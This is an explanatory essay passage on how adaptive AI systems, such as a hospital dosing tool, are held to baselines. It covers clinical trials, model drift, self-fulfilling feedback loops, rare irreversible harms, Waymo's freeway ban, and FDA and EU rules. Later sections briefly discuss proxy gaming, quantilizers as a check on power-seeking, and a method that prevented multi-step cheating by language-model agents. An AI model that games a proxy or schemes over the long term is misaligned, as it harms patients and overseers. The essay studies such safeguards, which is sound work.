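Everyone agreed on what local care was in Bangkok, but people disagreed about it in SUPPORT, a US trial that enrolled about 1,300 extremely premature babies at about 22 hospitals between 2004 and 2009. Such babies need extra oxygen, but too much can blind them by damaging the retina, and too little can damage the brain or kill them.

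The hospitals aimed to keep oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen, between 85% and 95%. The investigators randomly assigned each baby to the lower part of that range (85–89%) or the upper part (91–95%). About 20% of babies in the lower group died before leaving hospital, compared with 16% in the upper group. Among survivors, severe eye disease was about twice as common in the upper group.

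In March 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), found that the consent forms broke federal rules by not describing the foreseeable risks of blindness, brain damage and death. According to the template for parents, all the treatments were standard of care, so there was "no predictable increase in risk for your baby". The template did list avoiding eye surgery as a possible benefit.

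OHRP's letter also shows how often the standard had changed. Doctors gave premature babies plenty of oxygen in the 1940s, and an epidemic of blindness followed. When researchers tested lower levels in the 1950s, some nurses were so sure the babies would die that they turned the oxygen on at night. Blindness fell sharply and doctors cut back on oxygen. Then a 1973 analysis estimated that 16 babies might have died for each one whose sight was saved, and doctors began giving more again. In each period, a hospital could have harmed many babies while following the standard of care.

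The trial's defenders included its investigators, many bioethicists and the heads of government funding agencies, according to *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management*. They argued that nobody could have foreseen additional risks, because both groups received care within the usual range. *Comparative effectiveness research* adds that the evidence at the start showed no difference in survival within that range. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, which led the trial, instead pointed out that death rates in the trial were lower than usual, according to Associated Press' *US says preemie study didn't fully disclose risks* (2013).

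That last defence doesn't answer the criticism, because babies inside a trial may be healthier than those outside it. OHRP's concern was that many babies received a different oxygen level from the one they would otherwise have had. No one can say whether this left them worse off than usual care would have, because, as the American Academy of Ophthalmology notes, the trial had no group whose doctors adjusted oxygen for each baby across the full range. The death rate under usual care might have fallen between those of the two groups, or individual adjustment might have led to a lower rate than either.

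The same gap could appear in a learning system. Suppose the hospital defines its baseline as "any dose one of our doctors would prescribe". The tool could then move every patient to the worst dose in that range and still be within the standard of care. A safer baseline is the average result, for each kind of patient, of the doses doctors actually give. This takes more work because someone has to measure those results.

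In June 2013, OHRP acknowledged "widespread misunderstanding" about which risks researchers must disclose (OHRP, 2013). It paused enforcement in the case and issued draft guidance the next year. It closed the investigation in May 2025, according to a later HHS letter. *Oxygen saturation targets in neonatal care*, a review, reports that doctors still don't agree on the best oxygen target.

### When the comparator stops working as well

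Even a baseline that everyone accepts may lose its value. When investigators compare a new treatment only with an existing one, they infer that the new one is better than nothing because the existing one was better than nothing in earlier trials. This inference relies on the constancy assumption, that the existing treatment still provides as much benefit as it did in those trials.

Zidovudine's long course prevented 15 infections per 100 births in its original trial. A new course that was worse by no more than a six-point margin would still prevent at least nine. But if better general care had since cut infections to 9% without the drug and 3% with it, the same margin would accept a course that did nothing.

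In 2003 slides on drug trials, Ellenberg wrote that non-inferiority trials are reliable when the standard drug has a fairly large effect that is consistent between studies, as with vaccines and most antibiotics, but unreliable when the effect is modest and varies a lot, as with most drugs that relieve symptoms.

Baselines can move quickly. In 1993–94, 24.2% of babies born to untreated women with HIV at the two Bangkok hospitals caught the virus. In the trial's placebo group a few years later, the rate was 18.6%, and CDC didn't know why it had fallen. If investigators had given every woman a useless drug and compared the result with the old records, they would have seen the infection rate fall by almost a quarter.

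Something similar happened to the long course in Lallemant's trial. In that group, about 4% of babies whose mothers enrolled before December 1998 had HIV. The trial's totals imply a rate of about 9% for babies whose mothers enrolled later. The later mothers had weaker immune systems on average, which may explain part of the increase, and luck may explain some of the rest.

For the dosing tool, a change of five or six points would be larger than the tolerance. Suppose the hospital still assumes that its protocol succeeds with 60% of patients, so the floor is 57%. If patients have become healthier and the protocol would now succeed with 66%, a tool at 60% passes even though it is now worse than the protocol. If patients have become sicker and the protocol would succeed with only 52%, a tool at 56% fails. The hospital then goes back to the protocol, and treatment fails for four more patients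 in every hundred.

### Updating a model while the world changes

Statisticians call such changes in the data "drift." Continually updating the system and its baseline deals with drift only if recent data are a good guide to what comes next.

In *Dynamic Updating of Clinical Survival Prediction Models in a Rapidly Changing Environment* (2023), Tanner, Keogh and colleagues tested this first on simulated patients. They built each original model from 10,000 people, then changed the death rate or introduced a new treatment over the following year. Updating the model every quarter generally worked better than updating it once. In one scenario, a new treatment went to older people and those with a certain illness. By the last quarter, the unchanged model correctly ranked two patients by risk 72% of the time, compared with 76% for models updated with the better methods.

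The results were worse on real data. The researchers used the records of a million British adults to predict deaths from covid-19 between 2020 and 2021. They compared the unchanged model with three ways of updating it. Recalibration adjusts only the overall level of risk, refitting builds the model again from the latest data, and Bayesian updating combines the latest data with what the previous model had learned. The table converts their calibration results into the approximate number of actual deaths for each predicted death, so the ideal figure is 1.

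| Period predicted | Unchanged | Recalibrated | Refitted | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2020 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 1.8 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| February–April 2021 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The unchanged model was built on data from the first wave, so it predicted about eight times too many deaths in the quiet autumn. The recalibrated model was adjusted to the quiet months just before the winter wave, and that winter 24 people died for every death it predicted. The refitted and Bayesian models did well that winter, probably because they also used local case rates. But by spring, the unchanged model predicted the overall level of risk most accurately.

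A learner compared with this unchanged model would have had an easy baseline in autumn and a hard one in spring, so passing the test in one season would have been weak evidence that it would pass in the next. Updating is also risky when a fault in the data looks like a change in the world. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that a detector that monitors only the error rate may not be able to distinguish the two, and a system that adapts to the fault learns a false pattern.

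### When the system changes its own evidence

The changes discussed so far happen independently of the system, but a useful system also changes the world. If a tool warns that a patient is in danger and staff prevent the harm, the records look as if the patient was never in danger.

Suppose a hospital uses a tool that predicts bleeding. In each period, the hospital treats 100 vulnerable patients, 40 of whom would bleed without extra care. Extra care prevents three quarters of those cases. Staff provide it whenever the predicted risk is above 20%, and the tool retrains after each period on the latest results.

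| Period | Predicted risk | Do staff act? | Patients who bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 10 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 40 |

A locked model would have kept the number at 10 in every period, while the model that learns averages 25. Ordinary checks would approve the harmful update after the first period, because 10% of the patients bled, as the new version predicts, and the old version seems to overstate the risk fourfold.

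The error can also go in the opposite direction. If a tool predicts that a patient will almost certainly die and doctors stop treatment because of that prediction, the death makes the prediction look right.

This may already have affected data like those in the covid study. British officials used the original version of QCOVID, a related model, to decide whom to vaccinate first and whom to advise to stay at home. If those measures worked, deaths fell most among the people the model had rated most at risk. A later model trained on those deaths could underestimate those people's risk. Tanner and colleagues compare updating methods but don't separate this effect from the pandemic's other changes.

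Recording what staff did helps the hospital estimate the risk for patients who got no extra care. But if staff help every patient with a high score, there are no high-scoring patients without extra care to learn from. The hospital can still compare people just above the 20% threshold with people just below it. The comparison shows whether extra care works for borderline cases, but it shows much less about patients at 40%.

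Once every doctor in a hospital uses an AI dosing tool, nobody sees how patients would do under the old protocol. "Never worse than the status quo" then means never worse than an old estimate of how patients did under that protocol, which may have been wrong for years.

### Should some people stay on the old system?

The direct solution is for the hospital to keep a random share of patients on the protocol indefinitely as a comparison group, so that it always has a current baseline. A shopping site can do this easily. If it has 10,000 users a day, keeping 1% of them on the old page gives it 100 users to compare against each day, and those users lose little.

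Keeping some patients on the protocol works much less well at a hospital with 30 patients a week. If the hospital keeps a tenth of them on it, that group grows by about 156 patients a year. If the tool is five points better than the protocol, about eight of those patients miss out on a good result each year. If the tool has become five points worse without anyone noticing, about 70 of the patients treated with it miss out each year. The group therefore seems worthwhile if such a decline is reasonably likely. But with a group this small, the hospital would need more than five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, and by then hundreds of patients would have missed out.

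If fifty such hospitals each kept 2% of patients on the protocol and pooled their results, they could detect the same decline in about six months. Each would leave only about 31 patients a year on the older treatment. They would have to compare patients within each hospital, because a hospital with sicker patients could otherwise distort the result.

The hospital can also limit the comparison to patients for whom the choice matters, by calculating both recommendations for everyone and randomizing only when they differ. If the tool and the protocol agree on seven patients in ten, those seven get the same care whether or not they are included, and their results wouldn't help compare the two.

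None of this fully answers the ethical objection. After the Bangkok result, CDC and its partners stopped enrolling women in the placebo group of a sister trial in Côte d'Ivoire and offered the drug to all participants. A permanent group, by contrast, continues after the evidence favours the new treatment. When serious outcomes are at stake, such a group is defensible only while clinical equipoise lasts, and its members should know they are in it.

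A temporary comparison is usually the better choice in medicine. The hospital could repeat it after a major update or when its patients visibly change, and stop once it had a clear answer. The hospital would miss some slow declines between comparisons, but that is less harmful than knowingly giving some patients worse care forever. There is little reason to object to a permanent comparison group for web pages and shopping recommendations.

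### Average drivers and careful drivers

Regulators of driverless cars face the same choice. RAND's model of early release used the average human driver as its baseline, but that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads safer than they would be without the cars.

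An invented example shows how much these standards can differ. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance, and reckless drivers cover a tenth of that distance but cause 40 of the crashes. The other drivers have 60 crashes over the remaining nine tenths, which is equivalent to about 67 over the full distance. A driverless car that has 80 crashes over the full distance is 20% safer than the average driver but 20% more dangerous than a careful one.

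Whether this car makes the roads safer depends on whom it replaces. Reckless drivers in the example crash at a rate of 400, so crashes fall a great deal if they switch. If only careful drivers switch, crashes rise, even though the car is better than average. That is a good reason for the Act to have both aims.

Officials can calculate the average driver's crash rate by dividing recorded crashes by miles driven, but they keep no separate crash record for careful and competent drivers. The phrase "careful and competent" resembles the British legal test for careless driving, in which a court asks how such a driver would have behaved in a particular situation. Engineers can apply that test to a single manoeuvre, but they need further assumptions to turn it into a crash rate.

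The average also changes as driverless cars spread. If reckless drivers switch first, the people still driving will be safer on average and the baseline will rise. The baseline will fall if careful drivers switch first, and a car company could then pass the test more easily without improving its cars.

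## What harms does a guarantee on average performance leave out?

Even if the hospital chooses a good baseline and keeps it up to date, its dosing tool can meet the constraint while harming some patients, because the constraint applies to an average. The average doesn't show which patients do better or worse, and it leaves out anything the hospital doesn't measure.

### When a small group does worse

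In an invented example, one in ten patients taking a drug has kidney disease and clears the drug slowly. The existing dosing protocol succeeds for 60% of patients with the disease and 60% of those without it. An AI tool finds a new dosing rule that works better for most patients but gives too much of the drug to those with kidney disease.

| | Patients | Successes under the protocol | Successes under the new rule |
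|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 900 | 540 | 594 |
| Kidney disease | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 600 | 624 |

The overall success rate rises from 60% to 62.4%, well above the 57% floor, but the rate for patients with kidney disease halves. The overall rate would stay above the floor even if the new rule worked for none of these hundred patients.

This loss continues after exploration ends. If the tool doesn't account for kidney disease, it will correctly estimate that the new rule is better on average and apply it to everyone from then on. More data of the same kind would only make that estimate more certain.

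The constraint protects smaller groups less. With a tolerance of 5%, the tool can fail every member of a group that makes up 5% of patients, even if results don't improve for anyone else.

### Spending what earlier patients earned

A cumulative constraint also lets gains for earlier patients offset losses to later ones. Suppose the tool succeeds with 66% of its first 2,000 patients. That is 1,320 successes, 180 above the floor of 1,140. If its dosing rule then stops working and the tool succeeds with only 30% of patients, that margin shrinks by 27 for every hundred patients. The running total stays above the floor for another 667 patients, or about five months. The protocol would have succeeded with about 200 more of those patients.

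The hospital can limit this by letting old gains expire. If only the latest 300 patients count, the total reaches the floor after about 75 patients under the bad rule instead of 667. The tool can then explore less, and luck affects the total more.

The reasoning behind a running total is what medical ethicists call collective ethics, which seeks the greatest total benefit for a group, whereas individual ethics considers each patient separately. Sim (2019) uses this distinction in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* to argue that adaptive trials rest on collective ethics, even though their supporters often appeal to individual ethics. Most patients get the treatment that seems better, and this is supposed to justify giving the other treatment to the rest.

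Adaptive trials also treat people differently depending on when they arrive, though the early patients in those trials usually have the worse odds. One defence is that medicine always treats tomorrow's patients better than today's. Sim replies that people decide how to design a trial, whereas nobody decides who falls ill before a medical advance. A patient could wait for better odds, but only if others go first, and the sickest can't wait. Sim's reply also applies to the dosing tool, because the hospital chose to let one patient's good result offset another's bad one.

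### Does a floor under every decision help?

A per-decision constraint stops the tool from using past gains to offset worse decisions later, at least for risks it can estimate. But it protects patients with kidney disease only if their records show the disease. Otherwise, the tool's best estimate for each patient under the new rule is the overall 62.4%, so every decision appears to meet the 57% floor, including those that are bad for the patient.

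If the tool does record kidney disease, it can apply the floor to those patients separately, but it then has far fewer cases to learn from. Zuo and Stradi's results on limits that hold in every episode give a rough idea of how many cases it might need. Let d be the baseline's margin of safety and ρ the largest margin any policy could achieve. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes to find a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2. They also prove that any algorithm that meets the limit every time needs at least on the order of this many episodes.

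For the dosing tool, an episode is one patient's treatment. The protocol's success rate is 3 points above the 57% floor, and a rule with a 66% success rate would be 9 points above it. The search takes about 370 patients, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 12 weeks if the tool can learn from every patient, but more than two years if it learns only from the three patients a week who have kidney disease. With a tolerance of 1%, the search would take 16 years for that group.

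The hospital therefore can't set a separate performance floor for every group, for the same reason that it can't certify an update separately for each one. It has to choose the groups for which there is a medical reason to expect a different response. For a drug that the kidneys remove, patients with kidney disease are an obvious choice.

### Harms the reward does not measure

Suppose nurses have learned to keep doses low for patients who live alone, because nobody is there to notice if they start bleeding. The tool's reward counts only blood tests in range, not the harm this caution prevents. Higher doses bring more of these patients into range, so the tool raises their doses and records an improvement over the protocol.

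The heart drugs in CAST show how misleading a reasonable measure can be. They suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths, and a system rewarded for that suppression would have recorded them as a success and used the surplus to explore further.

The risk of unmeasured harm grows as a system searches harder for a high score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, describes how selecting for a proxy can stop it from tracking what people care about. Two doctors who choose doses in ordinary ways may differ little in unmeasured harm, but a tool that searches thousands of dosing rules for the highest score is more likely to find one that scores well because it does something harmful.

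The hospital can add a separate limit for any harm it can measure, such as bleeding within a month. This helps a good deal, but it only covers harms that someone has already thought of.

### Harms too rare to see

Even an anticipated harm may be too rare to show up in testing. If an event has probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n cases without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, a result known as the "rule of three".

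The hospital sees about 1,560 patients a year. If none of them has a fatal bleed, the tool could still be causing fatal bleeds in as many as one patient in 520. If the protocol causes a fatal bleed in one patient in 5,000, the hospital would need to see 15,000 patients without a fatal bleed to show that the tool is no worse. That would take almost ten years.

A tool exactly as safe as the protocol would pass that test only 5% of the time, because we would expect three deaths among that many patients. A tool ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time. Each major update also restarts the count, unless the hospital has good reason to think the new version carries the same risk.

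Such a harm hardly affects the average. If the tool caused fatal bleeding ten times as often as the protocol, it would kill one patient in 500. If each of these deaths counted as one more failed treatment, the success rate would fall by about 0.2 points, which is well within the three-point loss that the tool's tolerance allows.

### Why irreversible harm breaks the budget

A budget allows later gains to offset a loss. That works for Zonlex's revenue, but a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

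*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the usual sum of rewards with the product of each decision's probability of avoiding catastrophe. This product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The paper uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the baseline is perfectly safe. The system's average safety per decision is only 0.1% below the baseline's, which is within almost any tolerance. But its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 1,000 decisions is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

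The usual standard for good learning, that average regret falls towards zero, has the same weakness. An algorithm that makes 100 serious mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million meets that standard, even though the total keeps growing and each mistake could be a death.

Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. The learner can't recover from trying the wrong one, but may miss the good outcome if it tries neither. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here by trial and error. The learner needs information from another source, such as a person who already knows which action is dangerous.

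### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has one of the best safety records of any AI system compared with a human baseline. By its own analysis, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for comparable human drivers.

Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They also found a large reduction, with 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The rate was 76% lower than human drivers’ in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

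On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. On November 5, three of them had driven into lanes closed for construction on Route 101. On November 6, another had tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

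Waymo paused freeway rides in May. In June it issued a recall after at least 13 cases of its cars driving into highway work zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). It began gradually bringing freeway rides back in late July. California's motor vehicle department told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the danger was "imminent" because cars kept entering active work zones despite the earlier fixes. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its cars, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

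The ban is consistent with the crash figures. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them for a comparison. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone isn't counted as an injury crash, and road workers, who are most at risk, are a tiny share of the people near Waymo's cars. Even if none of the 13 earlier incursions had caused an injury, the chance of injury each time could still be one in five.

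California had good reason to ban Waymo from freeways before someone was hurt, because nobody had shown that Waymo was safer than human drivers there. A critic could object that the ban sends passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often. That would be a strong argument on city streets, but California left those open, and Waymo continued to provide more than half a million rides a week.

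Waymo's cars also haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, as the company acknowledges. Dividing the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2022 by the 2016 death toll gives roughly one death per 86 million miles for human drivers. By the rule of three, even 271 million miles without a death would be consistent with a rate as high as one per 90 million, so such a record would barely show that the cars were no deadlier than the average driver.

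Waymo evaluates each new software release before putting it on the road, so its fleet is closer to a series of locked models and is not an example of online learning as defined here. Its crash record combines many releases. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer says that constant changes to the software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult. Firm conclusions would be even harder to draw about a system that changed after every trip, because no version would last long enough to have its own record.

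### Staying close to what the baseline does

A baseline constraint limits how far a system's score can fall, but the system can meet that limit by behaving in completely new ways. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed designs that also keep the system's behaviour close to the baseline's. One is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016.

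1. Record which doses the hospital's doctors give to patients of a certain kind, and how often.
2. Rank those doses by predicted success.
3. Keep the best-ranked doses that together make up a fraction q of the doctors' prescriptions, such as the top 10%.
4. Choose among them at random, in proportion to how often doctors give them.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the exact definition, which divides the baseline probability of each action above the cut-off by q. If q is 10%, no dose can become more than ten times as common as it was under the baseline. The expected amount of any harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline amount, even for harms that nobody has measured or thought of.

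Suppose doctors misplace a decimal point once in 10,000 prescriptions and prescribe ten times the right dose. If the tool wrongly predicts that this dose is excellent, a system that always picks the highest-scoring dose will give it to every patient, while the quantilizer will give it to at most one in 1,000.

The bound is useless for common harms. If 40% of treatments fail under the baseline, the limit for a quantilizer that uses the top tenth of treatments is ten times that, which is more than 100%. The bound is more useful for rare harms, where testing is least practical. If doctors' usual doses cause a fatal bleed in one patient in 5,000, the rate under a quantilizer that uses the top half of doses is at most one in 2,500. The hospital knows this before using the quantilizer on any patient, whereas a test would take years.

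A quantilizer also does at least as well as the baseline on the measured score if its ranking is right, because the average of the best half can't be lower than the average of the whole. But it can only choose actions the baseline sometimes takes, so it can't improve on the practice of an organisation that always does the same thing.

The guarantee weakens when harm builds up over several decisions. Suppose a patient is in danger only after ten high doses in a row. A quantilizer that chooses from the top half each day could make that sequence 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as it was under the doctors. The hospital could instead apply the method to whole courses of treatment, so that no course becomes more than twice as likely, but it would then need to know how often doctors choose each course.

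The baseline must also be trustworthy. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) did not settle when a system could set its own cut-off as it learned.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that optimizing less strongly, as quantilizers do, would reduce performance too much, because it restricts all of a system's planning and not just the dangerous part. This objection is strongest for an agent meant to find new solutions, and weaker for a dosing tool, because doctors' existing choices probably include some good ones. The paper also discusses an alternative by Farquhar and colleagues, who train an agent only on near-term results and an overseer's approval, so that it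 has no incentive to develop elaborate long-term schemes. In their tests on language-model agents, this prevented multi-step cheating.

### Asking a mentor

A system can also learn about danger by asking someone. In the model that Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied, a learner sees each new case and either acts alone or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The learner never sees how dangerous an action was, so it relies on the assumption that the mentor's choice for one case is almost as safe for a similar one.

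In general, a learner that asks a mentor for help less and less often is provably almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. If the mentor follows a pattern simple enough to learn, however, the learner's total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, approaches zero over longer runs, and so does the share of cases in which it asks for help.

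Whether a doctor's rule is simple enough for the guarantee to cover depends partly on the patients. For example, the rule might be to lower the dose above a certain age. An adversary who could pick each patient's exact age could keep choosing ages near the cut-off, and the learner would keep making mistakes. The guarantee covers such a rule if the ages vary with some randomness.

The 2025 paper adds the goal of earning high reward when some actions can't be undone. The learner mostly follows an ordinary algorithm but asks a mentor for help when a case is unlike those it has seen. Its average reward approaches the mentor's, and it asks less and less often.

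That guarantee weakens as it takes more numbers to describe each patient. With n numbers, the bound on total regret over T patients grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for 10,000 patients is 1,000 lost successes with one number and about 4,600 with five. The hospital would also have to record the right numbers. Two patients may have the same recorded numbers even though one is taking an antibiotic that makes the usual dose dangerous.

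A learner that only matches its mentor protects the status quo but doesn't improve on it. A 2019 design by Vanessa Kosoy can do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. As Plaut and colleagues explain, its guarantee requires finite numbers of possible situations and hypotheses about how the world works. Other designs, by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, also let the learner ask a mentor, but their reward guarantees compare the two only starting from the situation the learner has already reached, so a learner that had already ruined everything could still meet them.

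All these designs need a mentor who is available in time, and most need the system to recognise when it can't handle a situation. Waymo's cars can already contact a human agent in uncommon situations, but they still drove into closed freeway lanes.

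## What do regulators and developers require of systems that learn after release?

A hospital that builds its own dosing tool can choose the baseline, the tolerance and the harms to watch for. If a company sells the tool to hospitals, a medical device regulator usually has a say in those choices too. For chatbots and coding assistants, developers mostly set their own rules.

### From locked devices to planned changes

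US medical device law was designed for products that don't change after FDA reviews them. A company normally has to apply again before making a significant change, which is slow for software that could improve every month. In its 2019 discussion paper, FDA conceded that the traditional system "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies". It suggested reviewing a plan for future changes together with the device, but thought it might need new legal powers to do so.

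Congress provided those powers in December 2022. FDA can now authorize a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes that a company may later make without a new application. The agency explained what it expects in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the August 2025 version keeps the same three-part plan:

- a description of each planned change
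- a protocol for making, testing and releasing those changes
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, both separately and together

The maker of the dosing tool might plan to retrain it twice a year on new patients. Its protocol would state where the data come from, which patients the company sets aside for testing, what results a new version must achieve and how the company will tell hospitals about it. The assessment might cover the risk that retraining helps most patients but harms those with kidney disease.

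The FDA recommends that companies list only a few specific changes, each with its own test. Every change should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and the device must keep its intended use. The agency gives hypothetical examples of changes that would and would not be acceptable.

| Device | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for intensive care patients | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting a crisis before it begins |
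| Software that analyses skin lesions | Working with more smartphone cameras | Giving results directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients with little earlier data | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs |

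In the ventilator example, the company makes a planned change but tests it with a method that was not in its plan. The company then needs a new application, because FDA authorized the test method along with the change.

The guidance is advice, and no company has to have a plan, but once FDA has authorized one, the company has to follow it. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", the legal terms for a product that a company may not sell, and FDA can seek to seize it. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also sets out when a change still requires a new application.

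### What must a new version be compared with?

FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original limits bio-creep, but even with both comparisons, a device can lose earlier gains. If the dosing tool had improved from 60 successes per 100 patients to 70, a two-point margin would let a series of updates take it back down to 58. A company could prevent this by comparing every update with all earlier approved versions. FDA hints at this approach when it asks companies how they will test new versions against "previously validated versions, including the original".

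The company proposes how much performance an update may lose, and FDA reviews the proposal. In FDA's example of an intensive care monitor, retraining must significantly reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. FDA leaves both the baseline and the margin blank. If the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points, the new version could miss 12 in every 100 emergencies instead of 10, a 20% increase. Whether fewer false alarms justify the additional misses is a medical judgement.

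If a new version fails its test, the company should record the failure and not release the change. It may retest if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, which is sensible if, say, a machine used in the test was faulty. But a company whose version has failed has a reason to look for such a cause, and retesting gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

The 2022 law also limits decline from one product to the next. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, the predicate. If each new device could use the latest modified version of an older one as its predicate, small losses could accumulate across the industry. The law therefore requires companies to compare a new device with the predicate as it was before any changes under its plan. A modified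 version can serve as a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later application.

These comparisons take place before release, usually on stored cases, so they work much better for software that reads scans than for the dosing tool. FDA also asks whether a company's data collection follows the rules that protect people in research, so a plan to retrain the tool doesn't by itself give the company permission to try uncertain doses on patients.

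After release, the FDA expects companies to monitor safety and performance, and asks whether they have criteria for going back to an earlier version. It doesn't recommend a specific level of live performance at which they must go back.

### Has FDA authorized a device that learns continuously?

The guidance covers software that updates itself automatically, which FDA also calls "continuous learning". A plan should state how often updates will happen, and whether every hospital gets the same version or each device adapts to local patients. FDA says only that it "will consider" plans with automatic updates. It advises companies to discuss these plans with it early and to set limits on how far the software may change.

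No authorized device is publicly known to learn continuously. Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, told an advisory committee in November 2024 that the agency hadn't authorized any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. Her statement is now two years old. The FDA had by then authorized update plans for other devices, but periodically releasing a retrained version doesn't make a device learn continuously.

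Even these more modest plans are uncommon. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that only 43 of 794 AI devices FDA authorized between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4%, had a plan. The share may be rising. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 12 references to plans among the 86 AI devices authorized in the second quarter of 2026, or 14%. However, the two counts may not use the same method, and one quarter is a small sample.

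Dabek and colleagues call the low numbers a possible "missed opportunity" and say that the barriers have not been identified. One likely barrier is that a company has to foresee its changes in enough detail to specify a test for each, which is hard for a developer that expects to discover what to improve only after release.

Outsiders also can't always see what a company has promised. Dabek and colleagues checked the available information about each plan for four elements: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the company would notify users. They found all four for only 72% of plans. A hospital that can't see the acceptance criteria doesn't know how much performance an update is allowed to lose.

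In June 2026, the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it describes as the first device software with patient-facing large language models (McGuireWoods, *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, 2026). In an August discussion paper, which isn't guidance, FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after release. The paper contains 26 questions (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026) and drew more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*).

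A device may rely on a general-purpose model from another company. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) notes that monitoring may have to cover this model as well as the device maker's own. If the supplier changes its model, the device could behave differently even if its maker changes nothing, and a plan that covers only the maker's retraining would miss the change.

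The FDA intends to draft guidance on generative AI in the year ending September 2027 and to finalize separate guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### What the EU requires

The strictest general duties in the EU's AI Act are for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and education, and AI in some regulated products, such as many medical devices. Two of the Act's provisions deal directly with high-risk systems that continue to learn after release.

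Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. Suppose a hiring system wrongly gives older applicants low scores. The employer then hires few of them, so the data on successful employees includes few older people, and retraining on it reinforces the error. Providers must design such systems to remove this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The employer could, for example, have people assess a random sample of applicants without seeing their scores. The Act doesn't prescribe a method or set a limit on bias.

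Article 43(4) of the AI Act is the EU's version of a change plan. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Providers of hiring software do the assessment themselves, while an independent body is usually involved for medical devices. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning, this doesn't include changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in its technical documentation.

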